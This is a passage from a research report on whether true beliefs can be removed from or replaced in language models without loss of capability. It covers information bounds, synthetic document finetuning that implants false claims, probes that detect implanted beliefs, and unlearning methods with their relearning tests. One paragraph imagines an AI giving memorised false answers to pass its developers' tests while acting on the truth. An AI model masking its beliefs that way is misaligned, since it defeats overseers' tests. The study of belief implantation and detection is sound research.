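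The ten-step calculation is cruder. It uses the same formula as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which a model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues point out that this assumes a constant success rate and no correction of mistakes. On these assumptions, a model that is right on 99 percent of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 of them. When they gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked for a running total, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no errors fell below half within 15 turns. This was partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem.

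Real models may therefore do better or worse than the formula predicts. Correcting mistakes would help, but a model that had lost T might also have lost what it needed to detect them.

In this example, training on ordinary text would do little to stop a developer's other training from erasing T, because it would penalise losing T by only 0.004 bits per token. The penalty would be heavy in training that rewards completing ten-step tasks.

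### When removal costs nothing

In the worked example, removing T has a cost because T helps to predict Y and nothing in R can replace it. The cost would be zero if T didn't help to predict Y, or if something in R could replace it.

The formula gives zero when T is redundant, meaning that R already determines T. A developer might find the state that marks "Paris is in France" as true and delete it without affecting any prediction, because the model can still work out the fact from others about Paris. The model therefore hasn't lost the fact. To erase it, the developer would have to change R until it no longer determined T, and that could harm every task that uses the changed parts.

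*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much of a representation could survive the erasure of a concept. If X is the original representation and A is the concept, a new version that contains no information about A can keep at most H(X|A) bits of information about X. For example, if X holds 20 bits and one of them records whether a statement is true, with true and false equally likely, the new version can keep at most 19. That would be a small loss, but the limit can't always be reached. The limit also doesn't measure how useful each bit is, and the lost bit may be the one needed for most of the tasks the model must still do.

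Redundancy is often partial. Suppose that R in the worked example contains a hint that agrees with T 90 percent of the time. The cost of losing T is then about 0.15 bits instead of 0.40. Accuracy falls only to 78 percent, and the chance of ten correct judgements in a row falls to about 8 percent. The damage is smaller because the hint still gives the right answer for nine claims in ten.

The other reason is that T may be irrelevant to everything the developer wants to keep, even if R leaves T completely open. A minor poet's birthplace might be an example. Once the developer excludes questions about the birthplace itself from Y, nothing left in Y depends on it, so the developer can erase it at no necessary cost.

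Only irrelevant truths are counterexamples to the argument from capability. A redundant truth fits the argument well, since deleting its marker is harmless only because the knowledge remains. The argument therefore holds only to the extent that irrelevant truths are rare. Irrelevance is a matter of degree, because the total loss from removing a truth T depends on how much T helps when it matters and how often it matters. A fact that saves 0.40 bits on one token in a billion is practically irrelevant. Many single facts are probably close to that, but a whole field of knowledge has many more chances to matter elsewhere.

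### A bound from research on fairness

Fairness researchers have studied a similar problem. A company may want to predict people's incomes without its predictions depending on their sex, and to know how much accuracy it would lose by doing so. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound on error that applies to any method. If a model's yes-or-no predictions are independent of which of two groups a case belongs to, the error rates in the two groups must sum to at least the difference between their base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its cases for which the right answer is "yes". The bound also applies whenever the representation used to make the predictions is independent of the group, because the predictions are then independent of it too.

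In the worked example, the groups are the true claims and the false claims, and the answer to predict is whether the verdict is "correct". The base rates of "correct" are 90 percent for true claims and 20 percent for false claims. A model without T predicts "correct" equally often for both groups, say a fraction q of the time. It must therefore be wrong on at least |0.9 − q| of the true claims and at least |q − 0.2| of the false claims. For any q, these two bounds add up to at least 0.7, so the two error rates do too, and at least one of them is 0.35 or more.

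The best strategy in the original example is to always predict "correct". This gives error rates of 10 percent on true claims and 80 percent on false ones, a sum of 0.9. The model does worse than the bound because it has no other useful information.

Suppose instead that R reveals the marker's habits. The marker writes "correct" without reading the claim on 20 percent of occasions, writes "wrong" without reading it on 10 percent, and judges it accurately on the remaining 70 percent. These habits produce the same base rates as before. A model that can tell which kind of occasion it faces, but doesn't know T, makes mistakes only when the marker judges accurately. If it predicts "correct" on all of those occasions, it mispredicts the marker's answer for none of the true claims and 70 percent of the false ones. These error rates sum to 70 percent, which is exactly the bound. Further knowledge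 could reduce the sum only if it carried information about T.

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for log loss, in which any predictor whose representation is independent of T has a loss of at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the entropy of T. Here that minimum is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 bits, which is exactly the loss of a model that knows the marker's habits but not T. With T, the model would predict every verdict perfectly, so removing T raises its loss by 0.7 bits, compared with 0.40 bits for the model that knew nothing about the habits. Other knowledge can therefore make a truth more valuable, although a hint that partly replaces the truth makes it less valuable.

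The 0.7 bits is a lower bound on the model's total remaining loss. It equals the increase in loss from removing T only if the model would otherwise predict perfectly. A footnote in the paper describes it as an increase even when the data are noisy, but this is wrong for the original example, where removing T adds only 0.40 bits.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a representation good enough to predict Y perfectly must contain at least I(T;Y) bits of information about T, which is again 0.40 in this example. So a model can't predict every verdict correctly if T has been completely erased from its representation. But this doesn't show that the model keeps a separate marker of truth, because the representation might contain only the verdict, which is itself evidence about whether the claim was true.

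Partial erasure weakens the bound. If the model still predicts "correct" 30 percentage points more often for true claims than for false ones, the error rates for the two groups only have to sum to at least 0.4. The bound also gives both groups equal weight, however rare one of them is. Average accuracy does not, so like average log loss, it can change little when a model loses a truth. If only 1 percent of the claims are false, losing T raises the model's overall error rate from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, even though its error rate on false claims rises from 20 to 80 percent.

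### Limited computation

The formula compares the best conceivable predictors, which can carry out any computation. Actual models can't, and this matters most for redundant truths. For example, the digits of a very large number determine whether it is prime, so if R contains the digits, the formula gives a cost of zero for deleting the memorised fact that the number is prime. But a model that has to answer at once can't work this out again, so the deletion makes its predictions worse.

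*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the best conceivable predictor with the best one in V, a limited family of predictors available in practice. In the paper's example, an intercepted encrypted message contains full information about the enemy's plans in the classical sense, but almost none that a reader without the key can use. Decrypting the message makes that information usable. Processing data can therefore add usable information about something else, although in the classical theory it can never add information.

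Applied to the removal of a truth, this gives the cost

H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|R,T),

where H_V is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to estimate differences of this kind. Researchers train one probe on a baseline representation padded with zeros and another on the baseline together with the representation of interest, then compare their losses. With R as the baseline, the difference estimates how much the representation of T adds for a probe of that type.

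Whether deleting a truth T also erases it depends on how much computation the model can use. A model that cannot recompute T in one pass through its layers might do so when allowed to reason for several pages, so the same deletion could count as erasure in the first setting but not in the second. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an extreme case. AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level from their rules alone. The rules and the learning procedure are short, so by the classical measures the trained network has learned almost nothing. By those measures, deleting everything it had learned about good play would have no cost, because the rules determine which moves are good, but replacing that knowledge would require repeating the whole training.

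### Imperfect training and clumsy methods

A real model may also have failed to learn how strongly verdicts depend on truth, in which case losing T will raise its loss by less than 0.40 bits. Removal can also raise the loss by far more than that. Suppose a developer removes T by fixing the model's marker at "false" for every claim and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The model now gives "correct" a probability of 0.2 every time, when the best prediction without T is 0.55. Its loss rises by about 0.83 bits and its accuracy falls to 45 percent. About 0.40 bits of that increase is unavoidable without T, and the other 0.43 comes from the removal method. Some retraining on verdicts could eliminate the second part by teaching the model to predict 0.55. A researcher can use such retraining to separate the two parts, after checking that it has not also restored T.

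Zhao and Gordon's experiment suggests how large the avoidable part can be. They trained one network to predict which adults in the 1994 US census earned at least $50,000, and a second to predict each person's sex from the first network's last hidden layer. They penalised the first network whenever the second succeeded. The table shows the results for three strengths of the penalty.

| Strength of the penalty | Gap between the sexes in predictions | Sum of the two error rates |
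|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

The moderate penalty removed most of the gap and added 0.02 to the error. Making the penalty ten times stronger added another 0.065 but hardly narrowed the gap further. The representation may have lost more information about sex than the predictions show, so some of the extra error may not have been wasted. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* finds similar problems with other methods, which in controlled tests either left much of the concept readable or destroyed all the useful information in the representation.

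Conditional mutual information measures what T contributes to prediction, but not where the network stores it. Methods that change a model's parameters can therefore do further damage that it doesn't capture. Even an irrelevant truth may share parameters with useful knowledge, and a crude edit will then harm both. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that, under two of three methods, damage to retained knowledge was about four times as high in the most entangled model as in the least entangled one.

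*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of entanglement. It assumes that changing the parameters by a distance d imposes a penalty of at least μd²/2 on retained performance, where μ is a positive constant, while any incidental improvement grows only in proportion to d. A large enough change must therefore do harm, and the paper also assumes that forgetting requires a change that large. The conclusion that forgetting does harm follows from these assumptions, and experiments are needed to determine whether actual networks satisfy them.

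The performance that a model loses in such an experiment is only an upper limit on the loss needed to remove the belief, because the method may do unnecessary damage. If any method removes the belief with little loss, the necessary loss for that model is small, however much damage other methods do.

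## Making a model believe a single falsehood

The smallest test of the argument from capability is to give a model one false belief and see what else changes. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, recalled that he had once asked people why it would be hard to build a general AI that believed 222 + 222 = 555. Enough of them objected to the framing that he gave up asking. Readers of his remark then tried to answer the question.

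### Why 222 + 222 = 555 is a hard belief to hold

Some answered that the error would spread. One pointed out that 446 is 223 + 223, which is 222 + 222 + 1 + 1, so an AI that believed 222 + 222 = 555 would have to conclude that 446 = 557. If 444 = 555, then subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1, so every number equals every other. An AI that gave up division could avoid this, because there is a consistent arithmetic in which the numbers start again from 0 when they reach 111, like the hours on a clock. In that arithmetic 222 + 222 is 555, since both sides equal 0, but an AI could not use it to count more than 110 things.

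The AI could instead keep ordinary arithmetic and treat 222 + 222 as an exception. That need not produce a contradiction, but one commenter argued that the AI would have no reason to use addition with an exception, and would define and use another operation that worked like ordinary addition. Even if its developers prevented this, it could multiply both numbers by 4, add the results and divide by 4. That gives 888 + 888 = 1,776, a quarter of which is 444. No whole number multiplied by 4 gives 222, so using this method on whole numbers would never require adding 222 and 222.

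The most detailed answer was about an AI that learns from experience. If it corrects itself when something surprises it, counting two groups of 222 objects will give it evidence against the false belief. Its developers would have to protect the belief from correction, and then protect that safeguard too. If the AI also checks its beliefs for consistency, it will have trouble reconciling this one with 111 + 111 = 222 and 111 + 111 + 111 + 111 = 444. The commenter thought the AI might use correct arithmetic in its own planning but give a memorised answer when asked "What is 222 + 222?" It would then pass its developers' tests while still acting as if the answer were 444. In this report's terms, the training would have masked the true belief.

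Another commenter asked how far the belief was supposed to extend. If Alice and Bob have 222 apples each, should the AI conclude that they have 555 between them? A developer could add a line of code that returns 555 whenever someone types "222 + 222", but this would bypass the AI without changing what it believed.

One participant disagreed and had written a paper on why such a belief would be easy to install in a general AI, if anyone could build one, and how developers could use it for safety. The other answers don't rule this out if the false belief is an exception that the AI applies only in some situations.

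In a 2008 essay, "Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies", Yudkowsky argued that cause and effect connect the facts of a lawful world, so a lie about one fact tends to require more lies about connected facts.

The harm done by making an AI believe that 222 + 222 = 555 would depend on where the error enters its arithmetic. If the AI treats this sum as an exception, it gets only one of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers wrong. But if it adds column by column, and a developer gets it to answer 555 by making it believe that 2 + 2 = 5, it will get every sum with a 2 above a 2 wrong. That is 25,920 of the pairs, or 3.2 percent, and the AI will make similar mistakes wherever else it uses 2 + 2.

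### Training on documents from a false world

Researchers have since tried to give real models false beliefs. The main method is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which Rowan Wang and colleagues described in April 2025. The developer first writes several paragraphs about a world in which a false claim is true, with supporting background and consequences. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and writes thousands of these documents. The developer trains the target model to predict their text, much as in pretraining.

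Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They began each generated document with a fixed tag, which the model was not trained to predict. Models trained without the web pages and the tag tended to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80.

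The need for a whole false world fits Yudkowsky's point that a lie needs further lies to support it. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a reader might ask whether the year would still be the same length, and the documents need an answer. In effect, the developer tells the further lies in advance. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the world description, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the false claim much less when answering indirectly related questions. Revising the documents to agree more closely with the false world also helped. Making them look more realistic, or attributing them to famous institutions, made little difference.

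The claims fell into four groups, based on how much of the model's existing knowledge conflicted with them. The last column of the table gives the result of a test for distinguishing implanted falsehoods from truths using a smaller model's activations.

| Group | Example | What the claim conflicts with | Result of the activation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data | All passed as true |
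| Events before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event | 3 of 5 passed as true |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge | Detected as false |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science | Detected as false |

### How deep the implanted beliefs go

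Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other methods. The first was to describe the false world in the model's prompt. They used the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second, AlphaEdit, directly changes selected parameters to replace one association, such as that between cakes and 350°F, with another.

Slocum and colleagues first checked whether the models used the claims in other tasks, including Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of a quantity from several guessed inputs. A model that believed the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. SDF and prompting both usually led models to apply the claims to such indirect questions, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is built for short statements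 linking a subject to an object. The researchers had to break each false world into many such statements, some of which made little sense alone. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each statement didn't reliably help.

Next they challenged the models in three ways. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and they had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. SDF beliefs mostly survived these challenges, except for some egregiously false ones, and the trained models often tried to persuade Claude that it was wrong. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often abandoned it.

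These challenges matter because a model can act on a claim without believing it. Before this work, one researcher had trained a Llama model on a false claim about honey spoiling and scored it on four tests of belief then in use. He then told the original model to pretend the claim was true. The pretending model scored 100 percent on all four tests, higher than the trained model. Slocum and colleagues tried a similar instruction, and their pretending model also did well on direct questions. But its score fell when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning, which suggests SDF does more than teach a model to pretend.

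More reasoning did not undo the beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, and the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on its belief in six implanted claims. Models switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through their reasoning at most 10 percent of the time. In one case, Qwen's reasoning included the common advice to bake a cake at 350°F, but its final answer was still the implanted 450°F.

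This is weak evidence against the idea that a capable model will notice and correct a false belief. The commenters on Yudkowsky's question imagined an AI that acts in the world, meets contrary evidence and keeps learning. These models had stopped learning before anyone tested them, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little reason to question their deeply held beliefs. Capability in the ordinary sense didn't protect models from SDF. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones believed the implanted claims at least as much as the smaller ones.

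SDF worked better on claims that were more plausible to the model before training. On most tests, the probability that the original model gave to the false answers explained about 60 percent of the variation in how well SDF worked. Less plausible claims also needed more distinct documents. Reducing the number from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, hardly affected belief in the more plausible claims but lowered belief in one egregious claim from 80 to 50 percent.

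### Searching for the difference between implanted and real beliefs

A model might defend a claim in conversation while its activations still represent the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues first tested for this with an ordinary truth probe, fitted to true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. For most SDF claims, the probe classified the false claim as true and the original truth as false. But it often did the same for claims that appeared only in the prompt, even though the model's belief in those had already proved shallow when challenged. A standard probe therefore can't establish that a model has really come to believe a claim.

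They then built adversarial probes, which search for any direction in activation space that exposes the implants. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and added statements on 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They fitted a probe to 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The fitting data included false implants, so the probe could learn whatever set them apart. The true implants made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising material from the synthetic documents.

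These probes detected the subtle and egregious falsehoods but missed every event dated after the training data ended and three of the five earlier events. To the extent that a linear probe can measure this, the model represented the missed claims just like truths. When Slocum and colleagues left out the true implants, the probes detected more of the earlier events.

An adversarial probe may detect an implanted claim for reasons other than the model's disbelief. Slocum and colleagues examined the features that one such probe relied on. Some responded to hypothetical situations, which could mean that the model stores the claim as something like a supposition. Others responded to how normal a text seemed. The probe may have been detecting words of surprise, which were more common in the generated documents than in ordinary web pages.

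Passing also doesn't prove that the model has lost the truth. A linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. For events after the end of the training data, the model may never have known the truth, so SDF may have had nothing to remove. The three earlier events are the closest this study comes to replacing a true belief with a false one, because the training data contradicted the implanted claims.

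### What happens to other beliefs

It matters to the argument from capability whether implanting a falsehood harms anything else. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that Qwen3-8B models that had each learned one false fact through SDF did as well as the original model, within the margin of error, on three standard tests: MMLU (many academic subjects), GPQA (hard science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

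The same models did become worse at telling real things from fictional ones, which these tests don't measure. The experimenters gave them the names of 24 real things and 24 fictional ones and compared how likely the models were to follow each name with the word "real". Some of the fictional names were famous, like Hogwarts, and others, like the Ondari River, were newly invented. One possible reason for the decline is that synthetic documents present many invented people and institutions as real. If so, much of the damage would come from the way the documents were written, not from the false belief itself. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* cites Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), which describes frequent use of the method, as evidence that SDF can harm a model in ways unrelated to the implanted fact.

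The damage affected only some judgements of truth. The experimenters translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words still appeared often when an SDF model processed a falsehood it had not learned, but not when it processed the one implanted in it.

Another researcher used truth probes to see how SDF affects related beliefs. He worked with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and three of the egregious claims: bad instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and a claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. For each claim he wrote 20 statements that should become more likely if it were true, along with their negations. One statement for the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. He also measured the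 gap between the average probabilities that the probe gave to plain truths and to plain falsehoods. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this gap was 0.88 before training. The table shows the results for that model.

| Implanted claim | Documents | Claim itself | Expected consequences | Negated consequences | Gap between truths and falsehoods after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad baking instructions | 40,000 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 | 0.78 |
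| New dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics varies by place | 80,000 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 | 0.67 |

The baking claim became much more probable, but the probabilities of its consequences hardly changed. For the mathematical claim, which is the closest of the three to 222 + 222 = 555, the probabilities of the consequences and their negations changed much more. The gap between ordinary truths and falsehoods also shrank the most for this claim. We would expect this from the weak conclusion of the argument, since more of a model's knowledge depends on mathematics than on baking.

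However, the number of documents would explain the fall in the gap just as well, since the gap fell by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.21 after training on 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 documents. Because the gap stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 after training on two sets of ordinary dialogue, the researcher concluded that training on falsehoods makes truth harder to separate from falsehood. But the gap fell to 0.75 after training on a set of mathematics problems, a larger fall than the baking claim caused. Some of the change may therefore come from training on any material unlike what the model usually sees.

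The probe's starting values are another reason for caution. Before any training, it gave the claim that mathematics varies by place a probability of 0.40 in the larger model and 0.68 in the smaller one. Neither model is likely to have been that unsure about it. In the smaller model, the consequences of all three claims became more probable, but the probabilities of some unrelated statements also changed. The changes in the larger model stayed closer to the target.

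Earlier work by Hase and colleagues also suggests that some beliefs have far more connections than others. In models of about 100 million parameters, they changed one belief at a time and recorded which others changed with it. A few beliefs influenced a large fraction of all the others. Many of the connections made no sense, though, and the beliefs most likely to change were already wrong. Changing many beliefs in a row was also much harder than changing one. An editing method that worked on single beliefs almost completely failed on sequences of changes until they trained it on such sequences.

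### Suppressing beliefs that are already false

If a model's true beliefs help it reason, then weakening its false ones should help too. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, tested this on three models with about 7 billion parameters. When a model answered a question wrongly, they had it supply a claim that would justify its answer. One model answered that the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, has the best camouflage in the Sahara. Its justification was that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the sand. Niwa and colleagues then trained the model to assign lower probability to this false belief and the wrong answer, and higher probability to a true belief and the right answer.

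Accuracy on questions not used in training rose by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions. Training directly on the answers, without the beliefs behind them, lowered accuracy in all nine cases. In a third version, Niwa and colleagues suppressed true pretraining passages that seemed to have led the model to its wrong answers, and reinforced passages containing the right evidence. This changed accuracy by −3.9 to +0.3 points.

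The contrast fits the argument from capability, since reasoning improved when false beliefs were suppressed and mostly got worse when true passages were suppressed. But Niwa and colleagues always reinforced true beliefs while they suppressed false ones, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the suppression contributed. They also didn't check whether the false beliefs were gone or merely less likely to come up. Despite the gains, the models afterwards gave wrong answers to 4 to 11 percent of the training questions they had originally answered correctly.

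### Isolated and central beliefs

More depends on a central belief than on an isolated one, and more of the model's other knowledge implies it. Few tasks depend on knowing the right temperature for baking a cake, and little else the model knows implies what that temperature is. So a developer can change that belief without making the model noticeably worse at anything else, and the model has little from which to work out the truth again. The sum 222 + 222 is a redundant truth because the rest of arithmetic determines it, so a developer could erase it only by damaging the model's ability to add.

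This also explains why the egregious implants were fragile. The model still had most of the physics that contradicts an inverse cube law, so a prompt to look for mistakes could lead it back to the correct law. If a model keeps the knowledge that refutes an implanted claim, its unchanged test scores show only that the claim can be added without harming its other abilities. To test whether the truth can be erased without such harm, a researcher would have to change a central belief so thoroughly that it survived every challenge, and then measure what else the model had lost, which none of these experiments did.

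The argument's strong conclusion, that no knowledge can be erased without damage, looks doubtful for isolated facts. The three earlier events that escaped the adversarial probes suggest that a falsehood can replace a known truth and look like ordinary knowledge. They are not yet a clear counterexample, because Slocum and colleagues did not retrain the model on related truths to see whether the old belief came back, and the benchmark results come from different models.

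### Can a model keep a falsehood in a compartment?

The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Its belief was compartmentalised, in that it relied on the false claim in some contexts and on the truth in others. This is roughly what the commenters expected of an AI that had to say 222 + 222 = 555, except that the model used the false claim in its calculations as well as its statements.

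Developers can also create such compartments deliberately. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a model trained to accept whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its prompt. The training documents covered thousands of false facts, and each document began with its own fact in the tag. On simple questions, a model trained on 10,000 facts acted on new false facts in the tag without mentioning their source 86 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the original model. In a smaller run at the chosen learning rate, the model was no more likely than before to believe the false facts when the tag was absent. A model trained this way on about 1,000 facts did as well as the original on the three standard tests.

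This model's activations showed no sign that it privately rejected the facts in the tag. Words such as "false" came up about as rarely as they did in an SDF model with its own implanted belief. But when a user twice insisted that authoritative sources disagreed, the model gave up its claim more often than an SDF model did.

A compartment avoids most of the loss of capability that the argument predicts, because the model can still use the truth everywhere else. But this also means that the truth isn't erased, and a different question may bring it back, as happened with gravity. A compartment may still be enough for a developer who only wants a model to act on a falsehood in a known situation, such as a safety test.

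The more a model's tasks depend on a truth, the harder it is to keep a false belief about it separate from the rest of what the model knows. An AI could say in conversation that 222 + 222 is 555 and still do its accounts correctly, as long as it never had to act on the wrong answer. But if it had to order parts for two sites that each needed 222, it would have to choose one total. Ordering 555 would waste 111 parts, and ordering 444 would mean that the false belief had no effect on what the AI did.

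## Removing a whole field of knowledge

A developer worried about misuse usually wants to remove far more than one fact from a model. Virology alone contains thousands of facts, and many bear on medicine, chemistry and ordinary talk about illness. If the weak conclusion of the argument from capability is right, erasing a field like this should damage the model more than erasing a single belief.

### Raising one loss while holding another down

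Unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, give the usual objective as

minimise −L_f(θ) + α·L_r(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L_f and L_r are its average losses on the forget set and the retain set, and α is the weight given to the retain set. Training on this objective pushes the first loss up and holds the second down. The retain cost is whatever rise in the second loss occurs anyway.

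The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so training that keeps raising it can go too far. A model that knew no biology would still predict a biology article moderately well from grammar and everyday vocabulary, but this training eventually makes the model do worse than that. Liu and colleagues observed this when they compared unlearned models with one retrained without the forget set. They also found that training on one batch of the forget set raised the loss on samples that training had not yet reached, because the predictions for all the samples depend on the same parameters.

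The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set. Halving a token's probability adds one bit to the loss whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.01 to 0.005, so gradient ascent can keep raising the loss by making improbable tokens even less probable. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a possible result, in which a model asked about the professions of an author's parents repeated the word "always" over and over.

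Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) reduces this problem by multiplying each token's loss by pᵃ, where p is the probability the model gives the token and a is a small positive number. If a is 0.1, a token with probability 0.9 gets about twice the weight of one with probability 0.001. Training then focuses more on tokens to which the model still gives high probability.

Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains the model on the retain set while rewarding it for moving its parameters as far as possible from their original values. Its objective does not use the forget set. Training should preserve the knowledge that the retain set exercises and let other knowledge decay.

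Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations instead of its predictions. It pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards random directions on text to be forgotten, and keeps them close to their original values on text to be retained. The later layers then receive something like noise when the text is about biology and normal input otherwise. A model could meet this objective by recognising the subject and scrambling its activations, without losing any knowledge.

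### Six models with different degrees of separation

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more collateral damage when the unwanted knowledge shares structure with the rest of what the model knows. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed. Earlier studies had varied the data or the method.

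They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. To separate biology from other subjects, they used selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for one subject. In each of a model's 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in that layer's small neural network for biology.

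During masked training, a biology article passed through the whole network, but the resulting update changed only the reserved parameters, so what the model learned from that article had to be stored there. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved parameters so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles as usual.

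One of the six models was trained without masking, and the others used it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training. Shilov and colleagues had designed the method so that developers could delete the reserved part after training, but Wybitul and colleagues left it in place and used masking only to control entanglement.

To check that this had worked, they averaged the final-layer activations over each of 1,024 passages per subject group and measured the distance between the groups. On all three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of masked training rose. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 percent, which left three relatively entangled models and three relatively separated ones. Two groups of non-biology articles also moved apart, though three to four times less. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that articles on medicine and other related subjects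 contain biology that the labels missed.

They then applied WGA, WDR and RMU to every model, with several settings and five random seeds for each. They stopped a run once the loss on biology exceeded that of a model trained without biology articles by a small margin, because any further rise would reflect general damage. Some models forgot more than others, so they compared retain costs at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. If they measured loss in natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, that rise means the models gave the actual next token about two-thirds of its former probability, on a geometric average.

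| Method | Retain cost in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated models | How clear the pattern was | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | The entangled and separated models formed two distinct groups | Also about 4 times |
| RMU | About 4 times | The model with 20 percent masking did as well as the separated ones | No clear order |
| WDR | About 1.3 times | The error bars overlapped | Same order, but the error bars overlapped |

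The adjacent subjects were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The model's performance fell more on these than on the retained subjects, partly because they are closest to biology. They were also in neither the forget set nor the retain set during unlearning, so the training did nothing to preserve performance on them.

These results support the third premise of the argument, that removing shared structure harms the other tasks that use it. They also indicate that entanglement depends partly on how developers train a model. But Wybitul and colleagues caution that masking may have changed more than entanglement. Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of parameters, which might itself explain why unlearning did less damage.

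### When a low cost is evidence of cheap erasure

RMU harmed performance on the retained material about a hundredth as much as WDR did. Even in the most entangled model, RMU made biology much harder to predict while barely affecting the rest. If RMU erased the biology, a developer can remove a field from a small model with almost no harm to its other knowledge, which would seriously weaken the argument from capability. If RMU only hid the biology, the result doesn't show how much harm erasing it would do. Wybitul and colleagues report no relearning test that could distinguish erasure from hiding.

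The difference between WDR and RMU would fit the argument if WDR erased knowledge and RMU masked it, because erasing would then do far more damage than masking. However, WDR rewards any change to the parameters, whether or not it relates to biology, so much of the extra damage may come from the method rather than from erasing knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a careful relearning test, which retrains a model on part of the removed material and checks whether it recovers the rest. They count knowledge as removed only if the model's parameters carry no information about the answer to a question. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the parameters after unlearning the date should be the same, apart from random variation in training.

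To test for this, they chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years in which unrelated events happened. They had a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining couldn't teach the model the facts in the test, so any accuracy above chance had to come from information still in its parameters. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the test, so that they weren't only testing whether the model had unlearned a particular wording.

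They divided the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. They tested gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers, mainly using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On three sets of facts learned in pretraining, the ratio was at least 88 percent for every method when unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5 percent. Guessing inflates the ratio a little. If the original model scored 80 percent on four-option questions, a ratio of 88 percent would mean that the unlearned model had recovered about 83 percent of the original's knowledge beyond guesswork.

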